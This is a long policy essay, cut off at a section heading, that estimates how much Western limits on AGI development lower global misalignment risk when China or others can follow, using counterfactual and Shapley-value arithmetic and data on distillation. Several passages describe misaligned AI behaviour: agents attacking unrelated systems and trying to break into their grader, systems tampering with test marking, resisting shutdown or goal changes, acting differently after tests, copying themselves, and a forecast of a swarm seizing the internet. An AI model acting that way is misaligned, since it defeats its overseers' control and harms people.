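# How much Western restrictions would reduce the global risk of misaligned AGI when others can follow

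## The question and its background

A common objection to restricting artificial intelligence in the United States and allied countries is that someone else, usually China, would build the same dangerous systems anyway. DMMF, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that nearly every discussion of slowing AI research met the quip "If we don't build AGI, then China will", and that nobody seriously challenged it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. The restrictions aim to prevent a misaligned AGI, which would pursue goals that its builders did not intend and cannot correct.

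A Western restriction is a ban, limit or safety rule on advanced AI development that binds only the United States and allied countries. One objection is that such a restriction would greatly harm the West and make nobody safer, because other countries can follow. How much of the global risk it would remove is a matter of degree, but people tend to argue as if it would either work or fail.

One assumption is that the restriction reduces global risk by the full share that Western builders account for (the raw share). This assumption usually fails. Western laboratories are ahead, so in most futures without a restriction a Western AGI arrives first. If it is misaligned and escapes control, what others would have built later hardly matters. If the restriction stops the Western laboratories, a follower (a state, company or group outside the restriction that could reproduce the technology) may get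 there first. The follower's system then adds to the risk, even if the follower has not sped up at all.

The opposite answer is that the restrictions would not reduce the risk at all. For that to be true, followers would have to be almost certain to reach AGI before the same horizon (the date up to which one counts the risk) and be no better at controlling it, or be so much more careless that this cancelled out the benefit of any delay. The answer depends heavily on the horizon. One commenter replied to DMMF that China very likely could not build AGI within a year, but probably could if left alone for a century. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes the common intuition that China would carry on at about the same rate until it took the lead, partly because Chinese companies learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from. The political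 scientist Dave Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes which uses of a technology are profitable.

The effect can fall outside the two extremes. A restriction could raise the global risk if the lead passed to a builder much more reckless than the one it stopped. It could also remove more than the Western share of that risk if followers slowed down too.

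### What "counterfactual" means

Suppose a town has two shops that sell fireworks. In a normal December, one sells 80 boxes and the other sells 20. Then the bigger shop stops selling them. Customers who would have bought 60 of its 80 boxes go to the other shop, and the rest buy none, so the town buys 80 boxes instead of 100. The bigger shop had 80 percent of the sales, but its decision to stop cut the total by only 20 percent.

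That 20 percent is the counterfactual reduction, the part that disappears because of the decision. It is measured against what would have happened that December without the decision, not against the previous December. If heavy rain would have halved everyone's sales anyway, the reduction does not include that drop. In the case of AI, the boxes stand for the risk of a misaligned AGI, and the customers who walk down the road stand for leakage, the part of the removed risk that reappears elsewhere.

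The question leaves out a different fear that people often have when they say "China will build it", which is that China will build a powerful AI and succeed in controlling it. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues on those grounds that democracies must lead. That concern is serious, but an AI that does what an authoritarian government wants is not misaligned in the sense used here, so it belongs in a separate account. The two fears are still connected. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would give a decisive military advantage, and that the greatest dangers come from a tight race in which both sides abandon caution. If he is right, a restriction that shrinks the Western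 lead without ending the race could make loss of control more likely.

### Why a builder might lose control

Developers train an AI system rather than writing its behaviour line by line. During training, a program adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the system's outputs score well on a measure the developers chose. The finished system has whatever tendencies raised the score, which may not be the ones the developers intended. For example, a system trained to pass tests may learn to tamper with the marking instead of doing the work.

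Misalignment in a weak system is a nuisance that engineers can usually find and fix. An AGI is harder to fix, because a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to stop its developers from changing that goal or switching the system off. It might behave well during tests and differently afterwards, or copy itself to other machines. If it also does much of the work of building its successor, a process known as recursive self-improvement, its developers may understand each new generation less well than the last.

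Nobody has yet seen a misaligned AGI escape human control. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a much smaller failure in July 2026, which it calls the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Hugging Face hosts AI models for others to download. In the incident, a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task without being asked to. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They also tried to break into the "grader", the software that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could, within six to twelve months, take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's forecast, and his company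 competes with OpenAI, though he adds that similar, milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

People disagree about how much the danger depends on who builds AGI. Amodei rejects the fatalistic view, which he compares to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that loss of control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. This dispute affects how valuable a restriction would be. If the risk depends mostly on the developer's care, a restriction that replaces a careful builder with a careless one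 could do more harm than good. But if nobody knows how to control such a system, it matters much less who builds it, and a restriction helps mainly by making AGI later or less likely.

### Who could follow

The followers are usually taken to be Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* names Zhipu AI, which develops the GLM models, and DeepSeek, which has been moving from American chips to Huawei's. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, the best Chinese model in November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 points, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Chinese state media prefer a figure that shows a smaller gap. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites the 2026 Stanford AI Index, which used a different measure in a different month and put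 the performance gap at 2.7 percent.

Other states could follow as well. A government not bound by the restriction might pay for its own project, or invite researchers and companies whose work the restriction had stopped at home.

Non-state groups, from small companies to criminal organisations, have far less money and computing power. But they can use open weights, the published parameters of trained models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Qi quotes JPMorgan's assessment that the Chinese open-weight models released in summer 2026 were close to the American frontier, meaning the most capable American AI systems at the time. A group that starts from such a model avoids most of the cost of making one, though it still has to get from there to AGI.

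### Bans, pacing, delays and safety rules

"Restriction" covers quite different measures, including full bans on the technology. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for such a ban, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the bill would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

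Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it. A government could cap the computing power that companies use for training, or limit how much they automate AI research with AI. Amodei would prefer to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety.

Under delayed release, laboratories keep building at full speed but wait longer before releasing each new model to the public. ChinaTalk argues that this is not pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the company. Delayed release still matters for followers, because they cannot study or copy a model they cannot access.

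Ordinary safety rules, such as risk assessments, outside audits and mandatory incident reporting, can reduce the chance that a Western AGI is misaligned without delaying its arrival much.

Real proposals mix these. A rule that lets a regulator refuse a model after testing is formally a safety rule, but it acts as a delay or a ban for any model that keeps failing.

### The slowdown debate of 2026

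By August, the AI frontier had become unusually quiet. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a caution flag in motor racing. He noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down, but pointed to a White House plan to vet frontier models before wide release and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body that would test models across the industry. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in use, including as the title of an open letter that Amodei linked to when he adopted the phrase in his September essay.

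In that essay Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a pause, the July incident and a sharp acceleration in progress since the summer as AI took on more of the work of building AI. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling strong ones. He now argued that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law required it. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step is a Western restriction in the sense used here, and Amodei held that the American lead over China limits how far it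 can go.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's proposal, but Washington mostly did not. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 13 September Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told Tapper that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate. Two days later Johnson told reporters that the country would lose its edge under a moratorium and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). He also rejected a transnational agency. President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", according to Reuters as cited in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). Neither man quite addressed Amodei's proposal, since Amodei had written that pacing does not mean halting.

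Karpf doubted Anthropic's motives, pointing out that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called for open development and condemned "fear-mongering". Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst whom Qi interviewed, predicted that no company would really slow down, because each wanted the others to do it. Later in September, the White House and Beijing agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord encouraged steps similar to Amodei's embedded evaluators.

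After the midterm elections, the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported in *Страх от загуба на контрол* ("Fear of losing control") that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which outlines a federal law. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. A much more capable model could not help build its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days, except in safety work. The essay leaves the values of the capability thresholds to a qualified agency.

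Anthropic also acted on its own, delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while smaller research runs continued. It adopted a 14-day waiting period, much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

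This is easy to overstate. The companies' measures were voluntary, Amodei described his own as experiments, and Anthropic had released two new frontier models earlier in November. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that the one federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted, an industry draft from October, would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models.

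### Mutual and unilateral pauses

In much of this debate, opponents criticise a unilateral American pause while supporters propose an international one. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this in a dialogue where a supporter repeatedly proposes a treaty with China and an opponent repeatedly replies that America must not pause alone. The satire draws on real statements by supporters. PauseAI, the largest activist group on the issue, says it is "primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", and that China must sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known proponent of a pause, writes that the aim is for enough major powers to declare themselves willing to halt together, not for one country to stop and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at the protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China,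 and then everyone else.

"China would race ahead" is a weak reply to most people who want a pause, because they already ask for China to take part. A better reply would be that China might refuse to sign, or might sign and cheat. thezvi would like Amodei, who still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", to say whether he would favour one that included all relevant parties.

Some people defend acting alone when the proposal is milder than a pause. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States may not need an agreement with China in order to regulate. Amodei's coordination among democracies would also go ahead without waiting for China. A federal ban like the Sanders–Casar bill can bind only those subject to American law, whatever its sponsors hope other governments will do. Even people who would accept only a treaty can use an estimate of what a Western restriction achieves alone,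 because treaties take years to negotiate and sometimes fail, and somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime.

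## How the counterfactual reduction is calculated

The simplest version of the calculation assumes that only the first AGI matters. If it is misaligned, it takes over and nobody can build another. If its owners control it, they use it to stop or contain any dangerous system that comes later. Both claims are open to doubt, and dropping the assumption changes the results a good deal.

### The basic formula

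Let w be the probability that the West builds the first AGI before the horizon, and c the probability that a follower does. The two usually add up to less than 1, because it may be that nobody builds AGI in time. Let m_W be the probability that the first AGI is misaligned if the West builds it, and m_F the same probability for a follower. The risk without a restriction is then

P0 = w·m_W + c·m_F

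A restriction can change all four numbers. With a prime for each new value, the risk under the restriction is

P1 = w'·m_W' + c'·m_F'

and the counterfactual reduction is 1 − P1/P0.

In an illustrative example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, w = 0.8, c = 0.15, and m_W and m_F are both 0.2. Out of 100 futures, the West is first in 80, a follower is first in 15, and in the other 5 nobody builds AGI. One AGI in five is misaligned, so the West causes 16 catastrophes and followers cause 3. P0 is therefore 0.19, and the West's raw share is 16 out of 19, or 84 percent.

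Now suppose that the West bans AGI completely, so that w' = 0. The ban would remove 84 percent of the risk only if all 80 Western futures became futures without AGI. If a follower builds AGI before the horizon in 45 of those 80, then c' = 0.6 and, if followers are as careful as before, P1 = 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The reduction is then 37 percent, less than half the raw share, and all of it comes from the other 35 futures, in which nobody builds AGI before the horizon.

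This 37 percent does not depend on how dangerous AGI is, provided every builder is equally likely to lose control. The probability of losing control is then a factor in both P0 and P1, so it cancels out, leaving 1 − 0.6/0.95. The reduction in percentage points does depend on the danger. The ban lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points if 2 percent of AGIs would be misaligned, and by 31.5 if 90 percent would be.

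Safety rules change a different term, m_W. If a rule halved m_W without slowing anyone down, P1 would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.11, a reduction of 42 percent. This is slightly better than the ban because followers gain no advantage. Such a rule may be much harder to write than a ban.

m_F is an average over the followers who might be first. If a ban made the follower most likely to be first a careless state project instead of a careful company, m_F' would be higher than m_F even though no builder had changed its behaviour.

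### Leakage and the break-even point

The leakage rate puts a number on "someone else will build it". Economists use the same word for emissions that move abroad when one country taxes carbon. Holding m_W fixed, the leakage rate is

L = (c'·m_F' − c·m_F) / ((w − w')·m_W)

The top line is the risk that followers add because of the restriction, and the bottom line is the risk that the restriction removes in the West. In the example, followers add 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09 and the West removes 0.16, so L = 0.56. Rearranging the definition gives

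P0 − P1 = (1 − L)(w − w')·m_W

For a full ban, this means that the reduction equals the raw share multiplied by (1 − L). Here that is 84 percent times 0.44, which is the same 37 percent. (For a restriction that also changes m_W, the bottom line of L becomes w·m_W − w'·m_W'.)

The leakage rate of 0.56 is also 45 divided by 80, because when all builders are equally dangerous, leakage is the fraction of the West's lost first places that a follower takes before the horizon. If followers had always been twice as likely as the West to lose control, the rate would double to 1.13. A rate above 1 means that the restriction has increased the total risk. A negative rate means that followers have also become less dangerous, so the restriction removes more than the raw share.

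A full ban breaks even when c'·m_F' equals P0. In the example, that happens when m_F' is 0.19/0.6, or about 0.32, so the ban raises the total risk if it makes followers more than about 1.6 times as likely to lose control as the West would have been. If followers were just as careless without the ban, the threshold would be a little higher, about 0.36, because they would already contribute more to the baseline risk. Followers' carelessness matters much less when they are unlikely to succeed. If c' were below 0.19, even a follower certain to lose control could not make the ban increase the total risk.

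A restriction can raise the global risk even if it isn't a ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that starts six months behind and builds up safety knowledge at half the leader's rate. Ignoring the follower, a leader that develops at full speed has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan, an economist, took this scenario figure from the AI Futures Project and does not present it as an estimate. One rule caps the leader's risk in any month, and another makes the leader's researchers work with an AI model from some months earlier. Ignoring the follower, the cap lowers the leader's risk to 65 percent and the older-model rule lowers it to 68 percent. But if the follower keeps racing, the cap raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the older-model rule raises it to 87 percent.

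Both rules backfire because they slow the leader late in development, when systems are most capable and each extra month is most dangerous. No rule slows the follower, so it can then catch up to the leader with systems that are just as capable but less safe. Both rules would have looked successful in an analysis of Western laboratories alone.

### Why the horizon matters

Suppose the horizon is so close that w = 0.4, c = 0.02 and, under a full ban, c' = 0.05. If every m is 0.2, P0 is 0.084 and P1 is 0.01, a reduction of 88 percent. The ban looks this effective because followers have had almost no time to start.

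Over a long enough period, c' may approach 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that better algorithms will probably let actors eventually build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. If somebody is certain to build AGI eventually, with or without the ban, P0 and P1 are both 0.2 in the example and the reduction is zero. A ban can then reduce the risk only by making the eventual builder safer. If the extra years brought m_F' down to 0.1, the reduction would be 50 percent.

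The formula only counts whether a catastrophe happens before the horizon. A restriction that delays a catastrophe from year 5 to year 40 therefore gives a reduction of zero over a century, even though the delay benefits at least the people who live through the years in between. I'd be suspicious of any figure for the reduction that doesn't state its horizon.

*An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, by the blogger niplav (2024), presents a long-run calculation of this kind. It compares a race to build transformative AI with a world where the United States drops out and China builds it alone about four years later. The calculation has no time horizon, so in effect c' = 1. The inputs are niplav's guesses, including an average chance of extinction of 10 percent if the United States wins a race, 20 percent if China wins one, and 15 percent if China builds it alone, since it would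 have more time for safety.

niplav concluded that racing was slightly better, with an expected value of 0.754 against 0.722 on a scale where 1 is the value of a future led by an international consortium. But extinction has very little to do with that result. The published averages imply that the United States wins about 53 percent of the simulated races, which puts the extinction risk of racing at 14.7 percent, against 15 percent for dropping out. The gap in value comes almost entirely from niplav's judgement that a future led by the United States would be better than one led by China, even if both kept control of their AI.

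The 53 percent is doubtful. niplav gave China a one-year lag but drew the two countries' arrival dates independently from very wide distributions, so China often won by decades, which niplav admits is not quite correct. If the United States won 95 percent of races, the risk from racing would be 10.5 percent, and dropping out would raise that risk by more than two fifths. On these guesses, whether the restriction does harm depends on how secure the Western lead was.

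### When later builders can also fail

The basic formula assumes that a Western AGI that turns out well protects everyone from AGIs that followers build later. A ban therefore removes that protection along with the danger. Gan explicitly assumes that the first AGI to arrive ends the danger from both countries, "for example through a defensive intervention", but does not show that this would happen.

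Suppose that it doesn't happen, and each AGI brings its own chance of catastrophe. Let b_W and b_F be the probabilities that the West and a follower build AGI at all before the horizon, whoever is first. If their successes and failures are independent, the total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − b_W·m_W)(1 − b_F·m_F)

The two brackets are the chances of getting through each builder's attempt safely. Continuing the illustrative example, let b_W = 0.9, b_F = 0.7, and both values of m be 0.2. The risk without a restriction is then about 0.29. Under a full ban, b_W becomes 0, and b_F might fall to 0.6 because followers have no leader to learn from. The risk is 0.12, as before, but the reduction is 59 percent instead of 37 percent. The reduction is larger because much of the follower's risk would exist even without the ban, in addition to the West's.

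The difference is largest over long horizons. If both builders are certain to reach AGI, a ban cuts the risk from 0.36 to 0.20, a reduction of 44 percent, where the basic formula gave zero. But a reduction this large depends on AGI being only moderately dangerous. If m is 0.9 for both, the ban cuts the risk from 0.99 to 0.90, a reduction of 9 percent. Western restrictions can't bring the total risk below the follower's own risk unless they also affect the follower.

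Gan's model illustrates the floor with a scenario in which the leader pauses for 12 months and moves its research effort into safety. If the first arrival of AGI ends the danger, the pause cuts the global risk from 80 to 29 percent, a reduction of 64 percent. If both countries go on to build AGI, the risk falls only from 99 to 94 percent, a reduction of 5 percent. The leader's 75 percent risk and the global 99 percent together imply that the follower has roughly a 96 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Even if both countries pause for 24 months, the global risk is still 79 percent if both then build AGI, against 7 percent if the first arrival ends the danger. These inputs are extreme, but the results show that the assumption about what happens after the first AGI can matter more than the length of the pause.

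The builders' failures may also not be independent, since alignment could be easy enough that everyone succeeds or so hard that everyone fails. niplav leans toward this view, and kept the estimate of China's risk as low as 20 percent partly because success seemed to depend more on the difficulty of the problem than on anyone's effort. If all builders would succeed or fail together, a second attempt adds no risk. The total risk is then 0.2 times the probability that anybody builds AGI, so the example returns to 0.19 without the ban and 0.12 with it, a reduction of 37 percent. The several-builder version therefore changes the answer when later AGIs remain dangerous and their failures are at least partly independent of the first one's.

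With several builders, the raw share needs a more careful definition. In some futures both the West and the follower would cause a catastrophe, so their separate chances can add up to more than the total risk. Gan therefore counts only the first catastrophe. For each month, the model multiplies a country's risk by the probability that neither country has caused a catastrophe yet, then adds up the months. In one of Gan's scenarios, where the leader develops slowly but stays ahead, the global risk is 57 percent, with 24 points from the leader and 33 from the follower, so the leader's raw share is 42 percent. The split shows how likely each country is to cause the first catastrophe, but not how much of the global risk would disappear if the leader stopped.

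### Overdetermination and the Shapley value

Philosophers call an outcome overdetermined when it has several causes, any one of which would have been enough. *Shapley values*, an essay on measuring the impact of people who act together, uses the invention of calculus as an example.

Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus at about the same time. If either had not, the other still would have, so *Shapley values* (2019) puts the counterfactual impact of each at zero, even though between them they invented it. The same can happen with harm. Suppose ten people can each copy and publish GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release does all the damage. Each person's counterfactual impact is then zero, because one of the other nine would have published it anyway.

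AGI may have this structure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from the premise that anyone building superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone. Rendall and colleagues add that responsible builders will disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. They also cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, though few of those could have reached AGI. If ten builders were certain to reach AGI, each with an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be 89 percent. Stopping one of them would lower it only to 87 percent.

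Counterfactual shares therefore need not sum to 100 percent, and they can sum to more. If a catastrophe happened only because two countries raced each other and both cut corners, stopping either one would prevent all of it, so each would have a counterfactual share of 100 percent.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among actors so that their shares always add up to the total. Each actor's share is the change in the total when that actor joins, averaged over every order in which the actors could join. Newton and Leibniz each get half the credit for calculus, and each of the ten people who could publish GPT-2 is assigned a tenth of the damage.

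In the illustrative example with first builders only, followers alone produce a risk of 0.12, and the West and followers together produce 0.19. Suppose that if followers disappeared and the West continued, the West would build AGI in 90 futures out of 100, which gives a risk of 0.18. The West then adds 0.18 if it joins first and 0.19 − 0.12 = 0.07 if it joins second. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.125. Followers add 0.12 if they join first and only 0.01 if they join second, so their Shapley value is 0.065.

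| Share of the total risk | West | Followers | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share | 84% | 16% | 100% |
| Counterfactual share | 37% | 5% | 42% |
| Shapley value | 66% | 34% | 100% |

The order of removal also matters when we remove causes rather than countries. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) gives two causes for three rival laboratories racing faster than they would under a common rule. They compete for a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the risk it creates. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap, which is its Shapley value.

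The counterfactual reduction is the right measure for a government deciding whether to restrict AI. Suppose the government has the political capital for only one policy, either the ban in the example or another policy that would lower the global risk by 0.09. The other policy is better, because the ban lowers the risk by only 0.07. If the government used the ban's Shapley value of 0.125 instead, it would choose the ban and leave the global risk 0.02 higher than under the other policy. Shapley values are suited to other tasks, such as dividing responsibility or the costs of a joint safety programme among countries that all contribute to the danger.

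The 2019 essay's case for Shapley values is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can end up with a worse result together. This is a real problem here because, if AGI is overdetermined, the United States and China can each calculate correctly that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing, and both carry on. But the counterfactual method can handle this if it is applied to their joint decision. A treaty that stopped every builder would bring P1 to zero and the reduction to 100 percent, however little each signatory would achieve by stopping alone. Gan's model of rival laboratories shows a smaller gap between acting alone and acting together. When one laboratory slows to the pace that a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound all of them.

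## How much Chinese developers gain from following American ones

The formula requires c', the probability that a follower builds the first AGI once a restriction holds the West back. This probability depends on how fast the follower moves with no one ahead of it, which nobody has observed. Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones while both sides race, and can try to estimate how much of the Chinese pace comes from following.

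### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI progress, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

These figures are based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places models on a single scale even when they have been tested on different benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), explains the method. For each benchmark, Epoch AI estimates how capable a model must be to score 50 percent and how steeply scores rise with capability. It then assigns each model the capability value that best predicts all its scores.

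Press reports often give the gap as a difference in scores rather than months. The Stanford AI Index's 2.7 percent comes from a leaderboard called Arena, where the gap was 17 percent in 2023, according to War on the Rocks. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* cites analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence, who had put the gap at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. These percentages don't translate into months. Gaining two points near the top of a test, where scores bunch together, can take longer than gaining twenty on a test that models have only begun to solve.

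Even when measured in months, "the lag" can mean either the time since the leader was where the follower is now (the backward-looking lag) or the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level (the forward-looking lag). Suppose the leader is 6 points ahead on some index and gains 12 points a year, while the follower gains 8. The leader passed the follower's present level six months ago, but the follower will need nine months to reach the leader's. The backward-looking lag depends on the leader's rate of improvement and the forward-looking lag on the follower's, so they are equal only when the two rates are.

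Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how the backward-looking and forward-looking lags differ. scaling01 gave it a provisional score of 155.5 on Epoch AI's index. The American models scoring just below and just above that had come out 5.3 and 4.4 months earlier, so China's backward-looking lag was about five months. The forward-looking lag was longer. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, with an estimated score of 161, in April. If Moonshot kept to its trend, it would reach that score in late December, 8.6 months after Mythos Preview came out. On the trend for the best Chinese models as a group, the lag would be 11 months.

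The choice of index mattered even more. On the Artificial Analysis index, the same method put Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. scaling01 distrusts that result because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 percent of the index, and Kimi K3 is strongest at coding. Someone who looked only at such scores could easily agree with Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), which argued that even if American laboratories pulled ahead again, China had shown it could close the gap quickly.

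American models did pull ahead again. In the autumn, Tom's Hardware cited an Epoch AI comparison that put the Chinese model GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had earlier forecast that Chinese models would match American ones that year, but on Epoch AI's index they did not. The researcher Zilan Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people kept describing China as catching up through a year in which evaluations consistently placed it behind.

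### Why release dates can understate the lead

Epoch AI dates a model by its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before that. Anthropic's employees, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the announcement. Chinese companies tend to publish their models quickly, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead.

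An AGI could escape before its developer releases it, so we should use internal dates to compare who would build AGI first, and public release dates only to judge what a follower could have learned from a model's outputs.

Benchmarks may also understate the gap between Chinese and American models. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Chinese laboratories look a bit closer than they are because they approach benchmarks differently. scaling01 adds that the index doesn't account for a model's size or how much reasoning it needs to answer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and still reasons less efficiently than American models, so it can cost more to run than an American model with a similar score.

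### What a follower can take from a leader

ChinaTalk uses "drafting" to mean all the ways in which an AI developer advances faster because another is ahead. Cyclists draft by riding close behind another rider, where they meet less wind and need less effort to keep up.

Distillation is the best documented way that Chinese developers gain from following American ones. A developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In the original technique, from 2015, the weaker model learned to match the probabilities that the stronger one assigned to possible outputs. Outsiders can't see enough of those probabilities, so today they train on the stronger model's text alone. Companies also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers.

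Imitating a stronger model saves money because its developer has already paid to find solutions that work. American frontier companies have no stronger model to imitate, so they rely on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and the training program rewards those that work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that this now takes more than half of their computing resources, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the successful solutions without repeating all the failed attempts. In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model.

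A follower still needs a large model of its own. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 percent on a competition mathematics test, with smaller models trained on its outputs. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. Models trained this way may also do well on the tests their developers had in mind and worse on other tasks.

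Followers can also copy methods after the leader has shown that they work. When OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other laboratories had reasoning models within months, some trained with several times less compute. Just knowing that an approach works saves a follower from exploring dead ends. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. Copying still takes time. A small academic team needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, and a new training run might take three months on top of the research.

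Developers that wait also pay less for training material. Frontier laboratories pay a premium for new datasets and for training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. Vendors often sell the same material more widely and for much less some months later. ChinaTalk describes a hypothetical case of two identical laboratories, one of which waits and pays a tenth of the price. The laboratory that waits gets the same training and can spend the savings on something else.

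People carry ideas between companies when they change jobs, publish or talk at parties, which helps the leader as well as the followers. Anson Ho, who wrote *Keeping up with the GPTs*, points out that American companies can study Chinese methods, especially when the models are open, and that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. He doubts that the side with less compute gains much more from these exchanges than the other side does.

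Finally, spies can steal trade secrets or a model's weights. LawAI warns against treating distillation as the same thing. Someone who steals the weights has the full model immediately, whereas a distiller has to train an imitation and usually gets a weaker model. Thieves can also take unreleased models, so holding a model back protects less against theft than against distillation.

### The scale of distillation in 2026

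In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, mostly about coding and the use of software tools, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Lambert considers DeepSeek's share too small to have affected its next model, but estimates that the other two together obtained between 150 and 400 billion tokens (word fragments). His team had used 20 billion tokens for one stage of training an open model, and thought ten times as much would be reasonable.

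In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba alone collected over 151 million in three months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The total was about eleven times the February figure, though some of the growth may reflect better detection. The figures are also one company's accusations about its competitors, and they exclude anything the same firms took from other American models.

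Counting messages does not show how much they helped. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the American think tank IAPS, notes that a stronger model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a weaker model's earlier training and sometimes bring no improvement. Large-scale distillation also takes substantial compute.

### Turning the advantage into months

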